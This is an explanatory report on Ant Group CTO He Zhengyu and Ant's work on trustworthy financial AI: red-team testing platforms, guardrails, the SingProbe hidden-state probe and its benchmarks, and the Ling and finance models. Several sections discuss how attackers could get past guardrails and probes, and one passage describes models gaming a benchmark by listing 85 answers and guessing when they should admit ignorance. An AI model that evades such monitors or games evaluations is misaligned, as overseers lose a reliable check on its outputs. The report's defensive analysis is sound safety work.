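# He Zhengyu on trustworthy large models and AI security in finance

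## He Zhengyu's career and his public statements on trustworthy models

He Zhengyu (何征宇) is a computer engineer and the chief technology officer (CTO) of Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay. His work covers the computing systems that process Ant's payments and the company's large models. A large model (大模型, the usual Chinese industry term) is a large neural network, such as a language model, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Ant uses these models to answer financial questions and, increasingly, to move money. It wants them to be robust, explainable, fair and protective of privacy, and calls AI with these qualities "trustworthy AI".

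Few of He's own statements on this subject have been found. The most direct is a March 2024 speech, known from a blogger's report. Far more material describes what Ant has built, but most of it comes from the company and his colleagues, and it is weak evidence of his own views.

### Education, Google and Ant

Ant is headquartered in Hangzhou and grew out of Alipay, which dates from 2004. Besides payments, it offers credit, insurance and wealth management to consumers and small businesses, according to the World Economic Forum's short company profile, *Ant Group Co., Ltd*.

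He Zhengyu was 40 in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI isn't the rival, the person who masters it is* (2025). He comes from Hunan and is the son of an accountant and a mathematics teacher. He won a place on a competitive programme that sends gifted children to university early, and by 15 he was studying engineering at the Beijing Institute of Technology.

He earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in Beijing and then a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Accounts differ on the field of the doctorate. *He Zhengyu*, a World Economic Forum profile page, places it in the School of Electrical & Computer Engineering. *Ant Group Unveils World's Latest Trillion-Parameter Open-Source Language Model*, an article by the technology outlet TMTPost on the NetEase (网易) portal, gives the field as computer science. The Forum's version is probably better because it names the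 school.

Conference slides support reports that He Zhengyu worked at Google. In May 2018, he and Dawn Chen, both speaking as Google staff, presented *Container Isolation at Scale* at KubeCon Europe, a conference for engineers who run large computing clusters. The talk introduced Google's gVisor, open-source software that isolates a program from the machine it runs on. According to the TMTPost article, he led the project, but no other source repeats this claim, and the slides establish only that he was one of the two people who presented it.

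He joined Ant the same year. According to the 网易 article, he later oversaw the move of Ant's systems to cloud-native software (software designed to run across clusters of machines), as well as energy-saving computing, the company's open-source strategy and confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine is processing it. The World Economic Forum credits him with leading Ant to the fifth generation of its technical infrastructure, which serves about 1.3 billion users of Ant and its partners. He became CTO in 2023, according to The Straits Times. By autumn 2025 he was also leading the team behind Ling (百灵, Bailing), Ant's family of large models.

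He was probably still CTO in late 2026. The latest direct evidence is his World Economic Forum profile, which lists him in the post on an undated page with a 2026 copyright notice. This evidence is weak because the text looks old. It describes his current focus as a cloud computing platform and doesn't mention large models. Two reports on Ant's management from the autumn of 2026 also mention no change of CTO. The journalist 张 (2026), in *吴敏芝出任新支付宝事业群总裁兼任蚂蚁CPO，蚂蚁加速押注智能体商业*, described a reorganisation of Alipay that Ant's chief executive announced on 21 September. The business news site Caijing (财经网, 2026) covered the marketing chief's departure on 13 November in *蚂蚁集团首席市场官陈亮卸任，转任蚂蚁集团资深顾问*. Neither report had a particular reason to discuss the CTO, so they add only a little evidence that he was still in the post.

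### What finance asks of a model

Large models hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or have no basis in their sources. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a film does little harm, but a wrong interest rate or repayment date can cost a borrower money. Such errors are hard to spot because they read like correct answers.

A model would need more than accuracy. It might describe an investment fund correctly and still recommend it to someone who needs the money next month, and a tester who checks only facts would miss this. The lender or broker also has to answer for the advice. If a model turns down a loan application, the customer or a regulator may ask why, and a plausible explanation that the model generates afterwards may have little to do with how it reached the decision.

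Models also face deliberate attacks. A payment company holds balances, identity documents and spending histories, and a model with access to them may disclose them to a stranger who phrases a request cleverly. Thieves have a strong incentive to keep trying new phrasings, so developers add guardrails, components that check a model's inputs or outputs and can block, stop or replace them. Ant's guardrails check users' queries against a store of safety knowledge, according to an account of the company's defences on besthub.dev.

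The stakes rise again with agents. An agent is a system built on a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as calling services or making payments; 张 describes the change as AI assistants going from chatting to getting things done and making transactions. A person who reads a bad answer from a chatbot can still ignore it, whereas an agent may already have paid. Alipay's AI payment service had completed 300 million agent payments by June 2026, as the journalist 涂 (2026), in *蚂蚁集团董事会换届*, reported. At that volume an error rate of one in 100,000, which would be excellent for most uses of a language model, would mean 3,000 wrong payments. (The rate is only an illustration. 涂 gave no error figures.)

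### His statements, in order

The earliest statement is the 2018 talk on containers, credited jointly to him and Chen. It is also the most detailed security reasoning with his name on it. A container is a package that lets many programs share one machine while each seems to have the machine to itself. Chen and He went through the standard protections one by one: running the program as an ordinary user instead of an administrator, removing its special privileges, capping its memory and processor time, and hiding the other programs from it. Even with all of these in place, every container on the machine uses the same Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw there can undo the other protections. Chen and He counted 2,046 catalogued Linux vulnerabilities since 1999, including 257 that let an attacker gain privileges, and cited one case in which a single malformed network packet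 could crash the kernel.

One remedy is a filter that lists which requests a program may make. Chen and He thought such filters useful but tedious to write and fragile, since a list easily ends up too strict or too loose. gVisor instead gives each sandbox its own kernel, which handles the program's requests and passes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker who breaks the sandbox's kernel still has to break the host's. Writing in the voice of a security engineer with a Bitcoin wallet to protect, Chen and He wanted more than one layer so that "no single compromise can steal all of my coins". They advised against gVisor for programs that use the kernel heavily or need direct access to hardware.

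According to an undated World Economic Forum profile, He Zhengyu "strongly believes" that security and reliability have to be the core of a financial institution's technical infrastructure, "more now than ever", so that business can continue without interruption. This is the profile's third-person wording, and it concerns infrastructure in general.

On 27 March 2024, He Zhengyu spoke about AI at the Fortune Innovation Forum in Hong Kong. The blogger PG (2024) published an account two days later in *Breaking the AI Accessibility Barrier*. "We deal with people's money, so safety and security are in our DNA," he said, tracing this to Ant's beginnings in payments. He said Ant rigorously tests all its AI products on its own platform, Ant Tianjian (蚁天鉴), and puts them through a technology ethics review, the Chinese term for an assessment of a product's social and moral risks. Of artificial general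 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn and reason across domains as a person does, he said, "The journey towards AGI is a marathon, not a 100-meter dash." He compared AI at the time to a teenager, capable of remarkable things but dependent on existing knowledge.

PG's main example of Ant's AI at scale was an Alipay feature that put users into scenes from classic films, which drew more than 600 million visits in 12 days over the 2024 Chinese New Year. This is good evidence that Ant's systems can handle heavy traffic, but it has little bearing on whether a model can be trusted with a loan decision, because an unconvincing film scene harms no one.

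He's last statement is from autumn 2025, when he spoke about jobs to about 300 people at an employers' summit in Singapore. "Don't see AI as an opponent that will replace you," he told them, arguing that the danger was competitors who master AI first. He also told The Straits Times that Ant had been using foundation models internally before ChatGPT became well known, "but we never thought it would become such a huge thing". By then he was leading his team to "focus 200 per cent on AI". This seems slightly at odds with his marathon remark of the year before, though a company can put all its effort into a technology and still release it cautiously.

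Any talks he gave at the big Chinese technology conferences have not been found. The most likely venues are the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (世界人工智能大会, WAIC) and the Inclusion Conference (外滩大会), both in Shanghai, and the internet conference at Wuzhen (乌镇). A long speech at one of these could considerably change this account of his public statements.

### The argument and its gaps

He Zhengyu's reasons for building security into the infrastructure are the easiest part of his thinking to reconstruct. A safeguard underneath a program, such as gVisor's second kernel, still works after an attacker has taken over the program, unlike a safeguard inside it, and developers don't have to remember to add it. This reasoning is persuasive for a company that runs payments for a billion people, and Ant's practice is consistent with it. In *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant*, two Ant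 engineers, Tan and He (2021), described how the company uses the software and acknowledged that users tend to treat its extra overhead as a "tax of security" (this He is Yong He, a different person). Ant is also a major user of Kata Containers, which gives workloads dedicated kernels, according to Ant Open Source's *Meet Ant Group* (2025). In 2026 Ant moved the technology staff of its consumer-finance business into its security organisation, according to 张. It is unknown how many of these decisions were He Zhengyu's own, though he was responsible for infrastructure for much of the period.

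The argument covers some of a model's risks much better than others. A sandbox can protect against leaks and hijacked software because it can stop an agent from opening a file it has no right to read, whatever the agent's instructions. It cannot check whether the interest rate in an answer is correct or whether a fund suits the customer, so hallucination and unsuitable advice require a check on the content itself.

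One way to provide that check is to have AI systems test and supervise other AI systems, an approach often called "using AI to secure AI". Ant does something like this with a testing platform that, according to besthub.dev, generates tens of thousands of test samples a day. But He neither argues for the approach nor uses the phrase in any of the statements traced to him, and his company's products alone don't justify crediting him with the idea.

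He has said little about controlling model risk. His Hong Kong remarks amount to a technical test, an ethics review and a preference for incremental progress, which PG summed up as technology with human oversight. The account includes no error rate that Ant would accept, no example of a product that failed, and no explanation of who decides when the test and the review disagree. 涂 put Ant's research and development budget for 2025 at a record 35.03 billion yuan, with trustworthy AI and security among the priorities, but did not say how much went to either.

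When one model checks another, the checker may have the same blind spots as the model it checks. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one hostile prompt in 100, and its guardrail misses one harmful answer in 100. If the failures are independent, one hostile prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful answer that gets past the guardrail. If the two models were trained on similar data, phrasing that defeats the first may well defeat the second, and in the worst case the rate stays at one in 100, the same as with no guardrail. Attackers who want money will search for phrasings that defeat both.

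He has no recorded answer to this for large models. The nearest thing is the 2018 talk, in which Chen and He went beyond calling for extra layers. They gave gVisor an independent kernel and wrote it in Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors common in older system software, so a bug in Linux is less likely to exist in gVisor too. The equivalent for models would be a checker that differs from the model in its training data or method, or one that is not a neural network, such as a rule that looks up the interest rate in a database. The ethics review that He described in Hong Kong adds a different kind of judgement because people carry it out, but they review a product before its release and will not see the individual answer that goes wrong months later.

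## How Ant tests and guards its models

Ant Tianjian, the platform that He Zhengyu mentioned in Hong Kong, tests models before release and uses guardrails to screen their traffic afterwards. In September 2026, Ant's AI Security Lab released SingProbe, open-source software that estimates risk while a model is generating its answer. Both use AI to secure AI. There is no record of He Zhengyu arguing for this approach, and he is not one of the 15 authors listed on SingProbe's technical report.

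### From Yijian to Ant Tianjian

Ant Group started with testing. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in September 2022, it announced an AI security testing platform, launched with Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The announcement did not name the platform, but AntTech's *Advancing Trustworthy AI to Industrial-Scale Applications* identifies it as Yijian (蚁鉴, also written AntJian). The platform appeared almost three months before ChatGPT and at first tested only robustness, meaning whether a model keeps working when its input is noisy or altered by an attacker.

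Tianjian (天鉴) began separately, as a content-moderation system. CAICT gave it five stars, the top rating, for both text and images in a 2022 evaluation, according to AntTech's *Ant Security's Tianjian Content Risk Control System Receives Five‑Star Rating*. Ant later joined the two. In a December speech, probably in 2023, the chief scientist of its security lab, Wang Weiqiang, used "Ant Tianjian" as the collective name for the Tianjian defence platform and Yijian 2.0, as AntTech's *Key Insights from Wang Weiqiang's Speech on Large‑Model Security* records. Yijian is therefore the testing part of Ant Tianjian. (AntTech is Ant's own technology channel. The site besthub.dev carries its posts as automatic summaries, so small details may be wrong.)

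By July 2024 more than 20 outside institutions in finance, healthcare and government had adopted Ant Tianjian, according to *Large Model Security Practice*, a white paper that Ant wrote with Tsinghua University, Zhongguancun Laboratory and others. AntTech describes the white paper in *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference*. *Large Model Security Practice* calls for models to be secure, reliable (consistent and truthful) and controllable (open to human understanding and intervention). Its financial case is Zhixiaobao (支小宝), Ant's financial assistant, whose safeguards include consistency checks. It also concedes that current testing concentrates on content and that complex agents remain a future challenge. Since Ant helped write the white paper and its own product is the main example, the number of customers is evidence of demand but little evidence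 of how well the product works.

### One question's path through the platform

Suppose someone asks a financial assistant for a relative's spending history and claims there is a family emergency. This example is invented, but the steps follow Wang's speech and a 2023 talk at the Pujiang Innovation Forum by Sun Bowen, Yijian's technical lead.

Ant uses Yijian to test a model before users ask it questions. Yijian generates hostile questions and uses dozens of methods to draw out bad answers. In 2023 it had over a million test cases and sorted risks to content, data and ethics into 199 subcategories, according to AntTech's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Secure AI*.

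In live use, the defence platform classifies the intent behind each question. This layer, which Sun called "fence defence", looks for basic risky intentions in the user's words. A request for someone else's records would presumably count as one. Another layer, "scenario defence", assesses risk in context, which matters because customers may freely ask about their own spending. If the model answers, further filters check the content and protect private data.

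When an attack gets through, Ant's engineers reconstruct hostile samples to learn how it worked, train the model on samples derived from the failure and test it again. Sun also described a "rapid defence" layer for quick fixes, presumably because retraining takes longer.

Retesting is informative only if the questions are new. If a model fails 200 of 10,000 questions and Ant trains it on those 200, a perfect score on the same 10,000 may mean only that it has learned those 200 answers. Automatic generation helps because it makes new questions easy to produce, but questions from one generator tend to resemble each other, and real attackers aren't limited to similar questions.

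Sun placed these steps within three stages of control, which describe Ant's methods in 2023. Ant first checked the quality of its data and removed toxic material. During training, it added hostile examples and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to make toxic output rarer. At inference, when the model answers users, Ant relied on reliability tests, explainability tools and structured knowledge. Clean data makes the later stages easier but cannot stop a model from inventing a repayment date, so much of the work against hallucination happens at inference. AntTech's records of Sun's talk and Wang's speech do not include the share of attacks that the defences stop.

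### Guardrails outside and inside the model

Most guardrails are models separate from the one they check. In 2023 Wang Jun, the head of Ant's wealth business, credited guardrail technology with protecting content safety and financial compliance in Zhixiaobao 2.0, 鉅亨網 reported.

Ant still develops external guardrails. One, *SingGuard*, checks text and images against rules that its operator can write in ordinary language, so a broker could add a rule against promising returns without retraining SingGuard. TechNode's *Ant Group unveils AI safety models for agents and multimodal systems* (2026) reported that Ant open-sourced a version for agents, SingGuard-NSFA, in July 2026. According to Ant Group's *SingGuard NSFA 2B GGUF*, this version inspects one turn of text at a time, before the agent acts. It might therefore miss a harmful plan spread over several innocent-looking turns. It also doesn't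 replace the checks on an agent's identity that Ant's Chen Liang described in 财经网's *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任* (2026).

智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026) gave the drawbacks of external guardrails as the reason for building one inside the model. An external guardrail can work with almost any model, but it has to reprocess text the main model has already processed. It may also warn too late if it waits for the complete answer, and checking more often takes more computation.

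SingProbe avoids the second reading. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, its layers compute lists of numbers, called hidden states, that encode the text so far. SingProbe feeds the hidden states from a shallow, a middle and a deep layer to a small classifier, or probe. The probe gives each token ten scores (Cui, Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *SingProbe Technical Report*). Eight concern the user's intent, with seven for kinds of risk, such as real-world crime, and one for "safe". The other two estimate whether the answer so far is unsafe and whether it contains a hallucination. When a score passes a chosen limit, the application can raise an alert, stop the answer or generate a new one.

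The probe for Ling-3.0-flash, one of Ant's own models, has 5.18 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with the model's 124 billion, so the probe takes little computing power to run.

Training it was harder because most safety datasets label only whole answers. A harmful answer may open with two harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to treat every token in it as harmful would start to flag harmless openings. Cui and colleagues therefore gave the tokens different weights. If p_t is the probe's current risk estimate for token t, that token's weight is

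w_t = exp(β p_t / T) / Σ_s exp(β p_s / T)

The sum runs over all tokens in the answer, and T controls how sharply the weights can differ. β lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the spread of the probe's estimates. Early in training, the estimates are nearly the same for every token, so β is close to 0 and all tokens count about equally. As the probe learns to tell tokens apart, β rises and the tokens with the highest estimates count most. These are usually in the harmful part of a harmful answer, while in a safe answer they are the probe's worst false alarms, so training lowers their estimates.

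The scores also give some warning of harm before it appears. Cui and colleagues took 500 questions, each with the safe opening of an answer. They recorded the probe's score at the end of each opening and had the model continue it eight times. About 2% of the continuations became unsafe where scores were lowest, and 43% where they were highest. A separate guardrail model judged the continuations, so both rates are approximate.

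### Results against other detectors

Ant has trained SingProbe probes for 29 open models with 0.6 billion to 753 billion parameters. 财经网's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全护栏SingProbe，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026) reported that SingProbe also connects to SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for running models. But inclusionAI's *Ling3-SingProbe*, Ant's download page for one of the probes, says these connections only work with Ling-3.0 models for now. A developer using a different model can download a probe but may have to write the connecting software.

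The probe slows the model only slightly. On Ling-3.0-flash, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and up to 32 simultaneous requests, it lengthened the delay between tokens by 0.18% to 0.45%. When it also processed the prompt, the first token arrived roughly 1% to 2% later. Cui and colleagues describe a controlled load test, although 智东西 called the overhead figure a production measurement.

The table gives their main accuracy results for Ling-3.0-flash. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, and a perfect score is 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

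| Task | SingProbe | Best separate guardrail or model | Best other method using hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the user's intent (F1) | 0.8674 | 0.8714 | not compared |
| Judging a finished answer's safety (F1) | 0.8728 | 0.8604 | 0.8652 |
| Locating harm token by token (AUC) | 0.9481 | 0.8988 | 0.9478 |
| Hallucination in supplied answers (AUC) | 0.8012 | not compared | 0.8000 |
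| Hallucination in the model's own answers (AUC) | 0.7271 | not compared | 0.6546 |

SingProbe most clearly outperforms separate guardrails at locating harm as an answer unfolds. Little of that lead seems to come from Ant's particular training method. Cui and colleagues reproduced the method of Constitutional Classifiers++, an earlier system from the American AI company Anthropic, with the same model, architecture and training data. The reproduction scored 0.9478, compared with 0.9481 for SingProbe.

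SingProbe detects hallucinations in supplied answers about as well as DRIFT, the strongest specialised detector. It did better than DRIFT when the model wrote its own answers and another model marked them against reference answers. Even there, its AUC of 0.7271 means that, given one correct answer and one false one, it ranks the correct answer as riskier more than a quarter of the time. A lender could not rely on that to catch a wrong repayment date. The probe also uses only the model's hidden states, which may contain no sign of an error if the model has learned the wrong interest rate.

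One of Ant's smaller claims is wrong. Cui and colleagues say SingProbe has the best intent score on ExpGuard, a test of specialised fields, but in their own results it scored 0.8825 and Granite Guardian, a guardrail from IBM, scored 0.9115.

### How SingStreamBench measures timing

Ordinary safety tests record whether a finished answer is harmful. SingStreamBench, the benchmark that Ant released with SingProbe, also measures when a guardrail reacts. A good guardrail does not flag a safe opening but reacts soon after the harm begins.

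To find where each answer became harmful, Cui and colleagues split it into sentences and gave Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese language model, the first sentence, then the first two, adding one at a time until Kimi labeled the text unsafe. Some cases are safe refusals of harmful requests, which reveal guardrails that react only to the question. Others hide a harmful passage behind a disclaimer or mix one harmful question with several innocent ones. People checked the 210 cases in the core set, and a larger version has 2,428.

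SingProbe's lead in locating harm comes almost entirely from this benchmark. On the core set it scored 0.9599, while the best separate guardrail scored 0.8896. On FineHarm, a dataset from outside Ant, SingProbe and the strongest version of Qwen3Guard, a rival guardrail, both scored 0.9549. Cui and colleagues found many doubtful labels in FineHarm, which could be hiding a real advantage for SingProbe. But Kimi-K2.6 also helped label SingProbe's training data, so the probe may have learned to place the start of harm where Kimi does. The human checks reduce this problem, though reviewers who start from a proposed label may be inclined to accept it.

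### False alarms when harm is rare

When harmful answers are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 950 real alerts and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 9% of its alerts are real. A company that blocked every flagged answer would lose 9,990 harmless ones and still let 50 harmful ones through. Cui and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested SingProbe on answers that Ling-3.0-flash wrote itself. SingProbe was right 96% of the time, but its F1 was only 0.6452, which they attributed largely to the small number of unsafe answers.

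Ant measured a false-alarm rate much lower than 1%, with the Ling-3.0-flash probe flagging 0.03% of answers to harmless questions. At that rate, the million answers would produce about 300 false alarms, and three in four alerts would be real. However, the questions came from public collections of mathematics, programming, science and general instructions, and few would sound dangerous. Customers of a payment company ask about stolen cards, frozen accounts and scams, often in words a fraudster would also use.

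According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), a single alarming word can set off a probe that judges an answer by its highest token score. The paper's remedy, requiring evidence from several segments of the text, improved detection by 35.55% at a 1% false-alarm rate. SingProbe uses the highest token score, but Ant trained it on harmful prompts paired with harmless ones on the same topic that shared much of their vocabulary, so that it could not rely on keywords alone.

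Bad advice seems harder to detect than forbidden content. SingProbe-Med, a medical version of SingProbe, is designed to detect errors such as wrong doses and is the closest of Ant's tests to a check on unsuitable financial advice. It caught 11.98% of harmful answers when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless ones, and 51.70% when the limit was 10%. At the 1% limit, 96.77% of its alerts were correct, but the reported rates imply that about 70% of the test answers were harmful. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, the detector would raise about 10,110 alerts per million answers, of which about 120 would be correct.

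SingProbe-Med also fully corrected fewer errors than the launch coverage suggested. 智东西 reported that it corrected 25.03% of the medical model's wrong answers. According to the technical report, only 12.58% became safe, and the rest of the 25.03% moved from "error" to "uncertain". The intervention also made 1.84% of the previously safe answers worse.

A noisy detector is more useful if its alerts trigger a second check instead of a block, and SingProbe can run alongside an external guardrail. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, about 1,000 of the 10,940 alerts would remain, and 90% of them would be real. But the number of missed harmful answers would rise from 50 to about 98.

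### What outside testing would add

Ant's results are good evidence that SingProbe takes little compute to run and is about as accurate as strong guardrails on public test data. The evidence that it outperforms competing methods is weaker, because Ant chose the comparisons, trained several of the competing probes and built the benchmark on which SingProbe's lead is largest. Outsiders can check much of this, since Ant has released the code, the probes and the benchmark.

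Outside testers could also try attacks that Ant has not reported testing. None of the published tests includes an opponent who has a copy of the probe and searches for wording that keeps its scores low. The open release makes such a test easy to run, but it also lets criminals search for the same wording. Outside testers could also write financial questions in several languages and keep them secret from Ant until the test.

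The outside involvement so far has been less independent than it looks. CAICT rated Tianjian's content moderation in its evaluation for the year in which it launched Yijian with Ant. In *M3-SafetyBench*, 杨, 程 and colleagues criticised existing safety benchmarks for concentrating on single attack methods or narrow tasks, and built a broader one for Chinese models. A research fund named after Ant paid for part of their work. The benchmark covers general use and education, not finance.

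The most useful figure for Ant Tianjian would be the number of harmful answers that pass the guardrails unnoticed. Alert counts don't include these answers, so Ant would have to let an auditor read a large random sample of the answers that raised no alert. In the example of a million answers, 50 of the 989,060 without an alert are harmful, so an auditor who read 10,000 at random would find about 0.5 harmful ones on average. It would be more practical to sample heavily from risky subjects, such as loans and transfers, and then adjust the estimate for how common those subjects are.

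## The Ling models and reliability in financial work

Besides adding guardrails, Ant has tried to make the models themselves better at financial work and to build software that catches their mistakes. He Zhengyu is most clearly linked to the general-purpose Ling models. Other people at Ant built the finance versions and the checking software.

### Ling-1T

Ant released Ling-1T on 9 October 2025. It has a trillion parameters but uses only about 51 billion of them for each token, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the Ling team's technical report. A design called mixture of experts makes this possible. In 76 of the model's 80 layers, 256 small blocks of calculation, called experts, replace one large block. A component called a router picks eight of them for each token, and one further expert works on every token. Training determines what each expert handles, and nobody assigns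 one to a subject such as loans or insurance.

The design reduces computation but not storage, since a computer still has to hold all one trillion parameters. The Ling team estimates that a conventional model would need about seven times as much computation for the same performance. It bases this estimate on a smaller model, Ling-flash-2.0, which uses 6.1 billion parameters per token and matches or beats conventional models with up to 40 billion.

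The team trained Ling-1T in FP8, a format that stores a number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors are much larger. To limit them, the team gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that an extreme value reduces precision only within its own block. Over 900 billion tokens, accuracy stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run, and memory use fell by more than 15%. That comparison covered less than 5% of the 20 trillion tokens used in full training, and errors could be larger on particular tasks, such as long calculations, despite the small average gap.

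Ant promoted the model mainly on mathematics and code. Ling-1T scored 70.42% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and used just over 4,000 tokens per problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.10% and used more than 5,000, as 网易 reported. The difference in accuracy is about a tenth of one problem out of 30, so the shorter answers are the more meaningful advantage.

In the launch announcement, Ant Group (2025) quoted He Zhengyu as saying that AGI "should be a public good". He called the open release of Ling-1T and Ring-1T-preview, a model from Ant's reasoning series, a key step in Ant's commitment to "open and collaborative advancement". His statement is about access and doesn't mention safety or finance. Open release lets a bank run the models on its own computers, without sending customer records to Ant, and test them for as long as it likes. But Ant cannot recall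 a faulty version or make anyone use its guardrails.

He Zhengyu was leading the Ling team at the time. By September 2026 the head of the Ling models was Xi Ting (西亭), who also runs Ant's department for foundational AI technology, according to 智东西's *蚂蚁百灵负责人：AGI不止Coding一条路，好模型要走向真实世界* (2026). Xi Ting is probably a work nickname, which Ant's staff commonly use, but the different job title suggests that this is someone other than He, who may still oversee the work as CTO. Xi Ting's explanations of the newer models are therefore not evidence of He's views.

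### Training on cheaper chips

He Zhengyu is listed as an author of *Every FLOP Counts* (March 2025), a report on two earlier models, Ling-Lite and Ling-Plus. The most powerful chips were scarce and expensive, so the Ling team trained Ling-Plus, which has 290 billion parameters, on five kinds of hardware. The team put the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan with the most powerful chips and 5.08 million with weaker ones, a saving of 20%. Over the 9 trillion tokens that Ling-Plus needed, the saving would be about 11.4 million yuan.

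The saving probably depends on one of the four weaker chips. At the prices the team lists, that chip offers a peak of about 53 trillion operations a second for each yuan of hourly cost, compared with about 36 trillion for the most powerful chip and 26 to 31 trillion for the other three. It was also the easiest to obtain. Peak speeds overstate what chips achieve in practice, and the estimate covers computing costs but not the engineers' work of moving a training run between incompatible machines.

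The Ling team found that tiny differences in precision between chips accumulated over a long training run and could change the outcome significantly. A lender that has tested one version of a model therefore can't assume that a version trained on other hardware will make the same mistakes.

Xi Ting told 智东西 that after the trillion-parameter release the team felt such heavy use of chips did not suit China's circumstances, and tried to fit the same ability into a smaller model. Ant still released a trillion-parameter successor to Ling-1T, called Ling-2.5-1T. FinTech Weekly's *Ant Group Expands Open AI Models With Ling-2.5-1T and Ring-2.5-1T* reports Ant's claim that this model used about 5,890 tokens on AIME problems where comparable models needed 15,000 to 23,000. The smaller model, Ling-3.0-flash, followed in July 2026, and Ant Group (2026) presented it as a fast model for agents. It uses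 5.1 billion of its 124 billion parameters per token. According to Ant Group, it matches or beats the trillion-parameter Ring-2.6-1T on key benchmarks while using about 8% as many parameters per token. A cheaper model could also be more reliable in practice, because a company can afford to have it check or redo its work.

### Agentar-Fin-R1

Ant's first large model, in 2023, was a financial one, according to *Jack Ma-backed Ant Group releases new AI model to rival DeepSeek, OpenAI* (2025). That year Ant also published Fin-Eval, its own test of financial skills, and it has kept writing tests for its own finance models since.

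Ant Digital Technologies, the group's arm for business customers, launched Agentar-Fin-R1 in July 2025, according to KrASIA's *Ant debuts finance-focused large model as AI takes hold in banking*. It isn't a Ling model. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, both trained from Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. He Zhengyu is not one of the paper's 13 authors.

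Most of the financial training data was synthetic. Zheng and colleagues collected material from regulators and financial institutions, and had AI agents turn it into questions with worked reasoning and answers. Another agent made existing questions harder. Each example had a label pairing a field, such as insurance, with a task, such as working out what a customer wants. The researchers then compared several models' answers to the same questions, used a separate model to check the reasoning, and had financial experts review a sample. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than the experts' review, since the models may make the same mistakes.

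The training concentrated on tasks the model found hard. For each type of task, the starting weight was

w = α(1 − p) + β max(0, r − p) + γ

Here p is the share of sample questions that the model solves within a fixed number of attempts, and r is the average for a group of other models. The constants α, β and γ set the importance of each part. Suppose α and β are 1 and γ is 0.1. A task that every model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.2. If Agentar solves another task 40% of the time and the other models average 70%, that task gets a weight of 1.0, five times as much. In a trial, the smaller model averaged 75.95 across five tests when trained on half the data with labels and weights, compared with 74.82 when trained on all 300,000 examples without them.

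Zheng and colleagues compared Agentar with 14 other models. Two of the financial tests came from outside Ant: FinanceIQ, from the Chinese financial technology company Du Xiaoman, and FinEval 1.0, which is unrelated to Ant's Fin-Eval. Ant wrote the third, Finova, which has 1,350 questions, including queries from real business. The table gives the Finova scores, in per cent, for the larger version of Agentar.

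| Finova task | Questions | Agentar-Fin-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B, its starting point | Best model from outside Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what the user wants | 150 | 66.67 | 60.67 | 60.67 |
| Recognising financial terms | 360 | 86.73 | 72.20 | 80.36 |
| Choosing the right tools | 258 | 53.87 | 41.09 | 51.55 |
| Answering only from supplied facts | 100 | 69.00 | 44.00 | 57.00 |
| Complex reasoning | 282 | 56.33 | 54.29 | 54.96 |
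| Safety and compliance | 200 | 87.00 | 84.50 | 85.00 |

The extra training clearly helped, with Agentar gaining 7 to 9 points over Qwen3-32B on the two outside tests and about 10 on Finova. Its lead over the best competitor depends much more on who wrote the test, at 2.8 points on each of the outside tests and 8.2 on Finova. Zheng and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the tests, but several Finova tasks match the task types Ant used to organise the training data. Finova is probably a good measure of what Ant needs from a model, but a weaker measure of general financial ability.

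The fourth row is the most relevant to hallucination because it tested whether Agentar kept to the facts it received. Agentar scored 25 points higher than Qwen3-32B, a large gain even on 100 questions, though it still failed 31 of them. The safety result is much less impressive than Zheng and colleagues suggest when they describe Agentar's score as "far exceeding the performance of all other models". On a test of 200 questions, 87% is only four more correct answers than 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. A bank would also want to know which 26 questions Agentar got wrong.

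### Ling-3.0-flash-Fin

Ling-3.0-flash-Fin, Ant's first finance model in the Ling family, came out in September 2026 as an open model for investment research (Ant Group, 2026). It finds information in official sources, reconciles conflicting figures, updates valuation spreadsheets and drafts reports. Ant made it by further training Ling-3.0-flash on financial data, with help from financial institutions and other experts.

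Yue Yin (月引), who leads the finance model, told 智东西 why the team chose investment research. Other AI companies earn most of their financial revenue from banks, mainly through customer service and loan approval, which Yue Yin considered too easy to show what a specialised model can do. Investment research is harder, and parts of it can be checked. The team started with those parts, such as whether a valuation model follows from its inputs, rather than with forecasts, which are largely a matter of judgement. Yue Yin said two out of three samples from overseas data suppliers were wrong, so Ant brought in people with 10 to 20 years of market experience to help prepare the data.

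The team also tried to train the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Lingyao (零幺), who leads work on the base language model, said that on most benchmarks any answer has some chance of earning points and "I don't know" has none, so training on them encourages guessing. Yue Yin had seen models respond to one financial benchmark by listing 85 possible answers, when a real analyst would accept two or three. In training, Ant penalises such behaviour and gives extra weight to declining to answer when the model would otherwise hallucinate.

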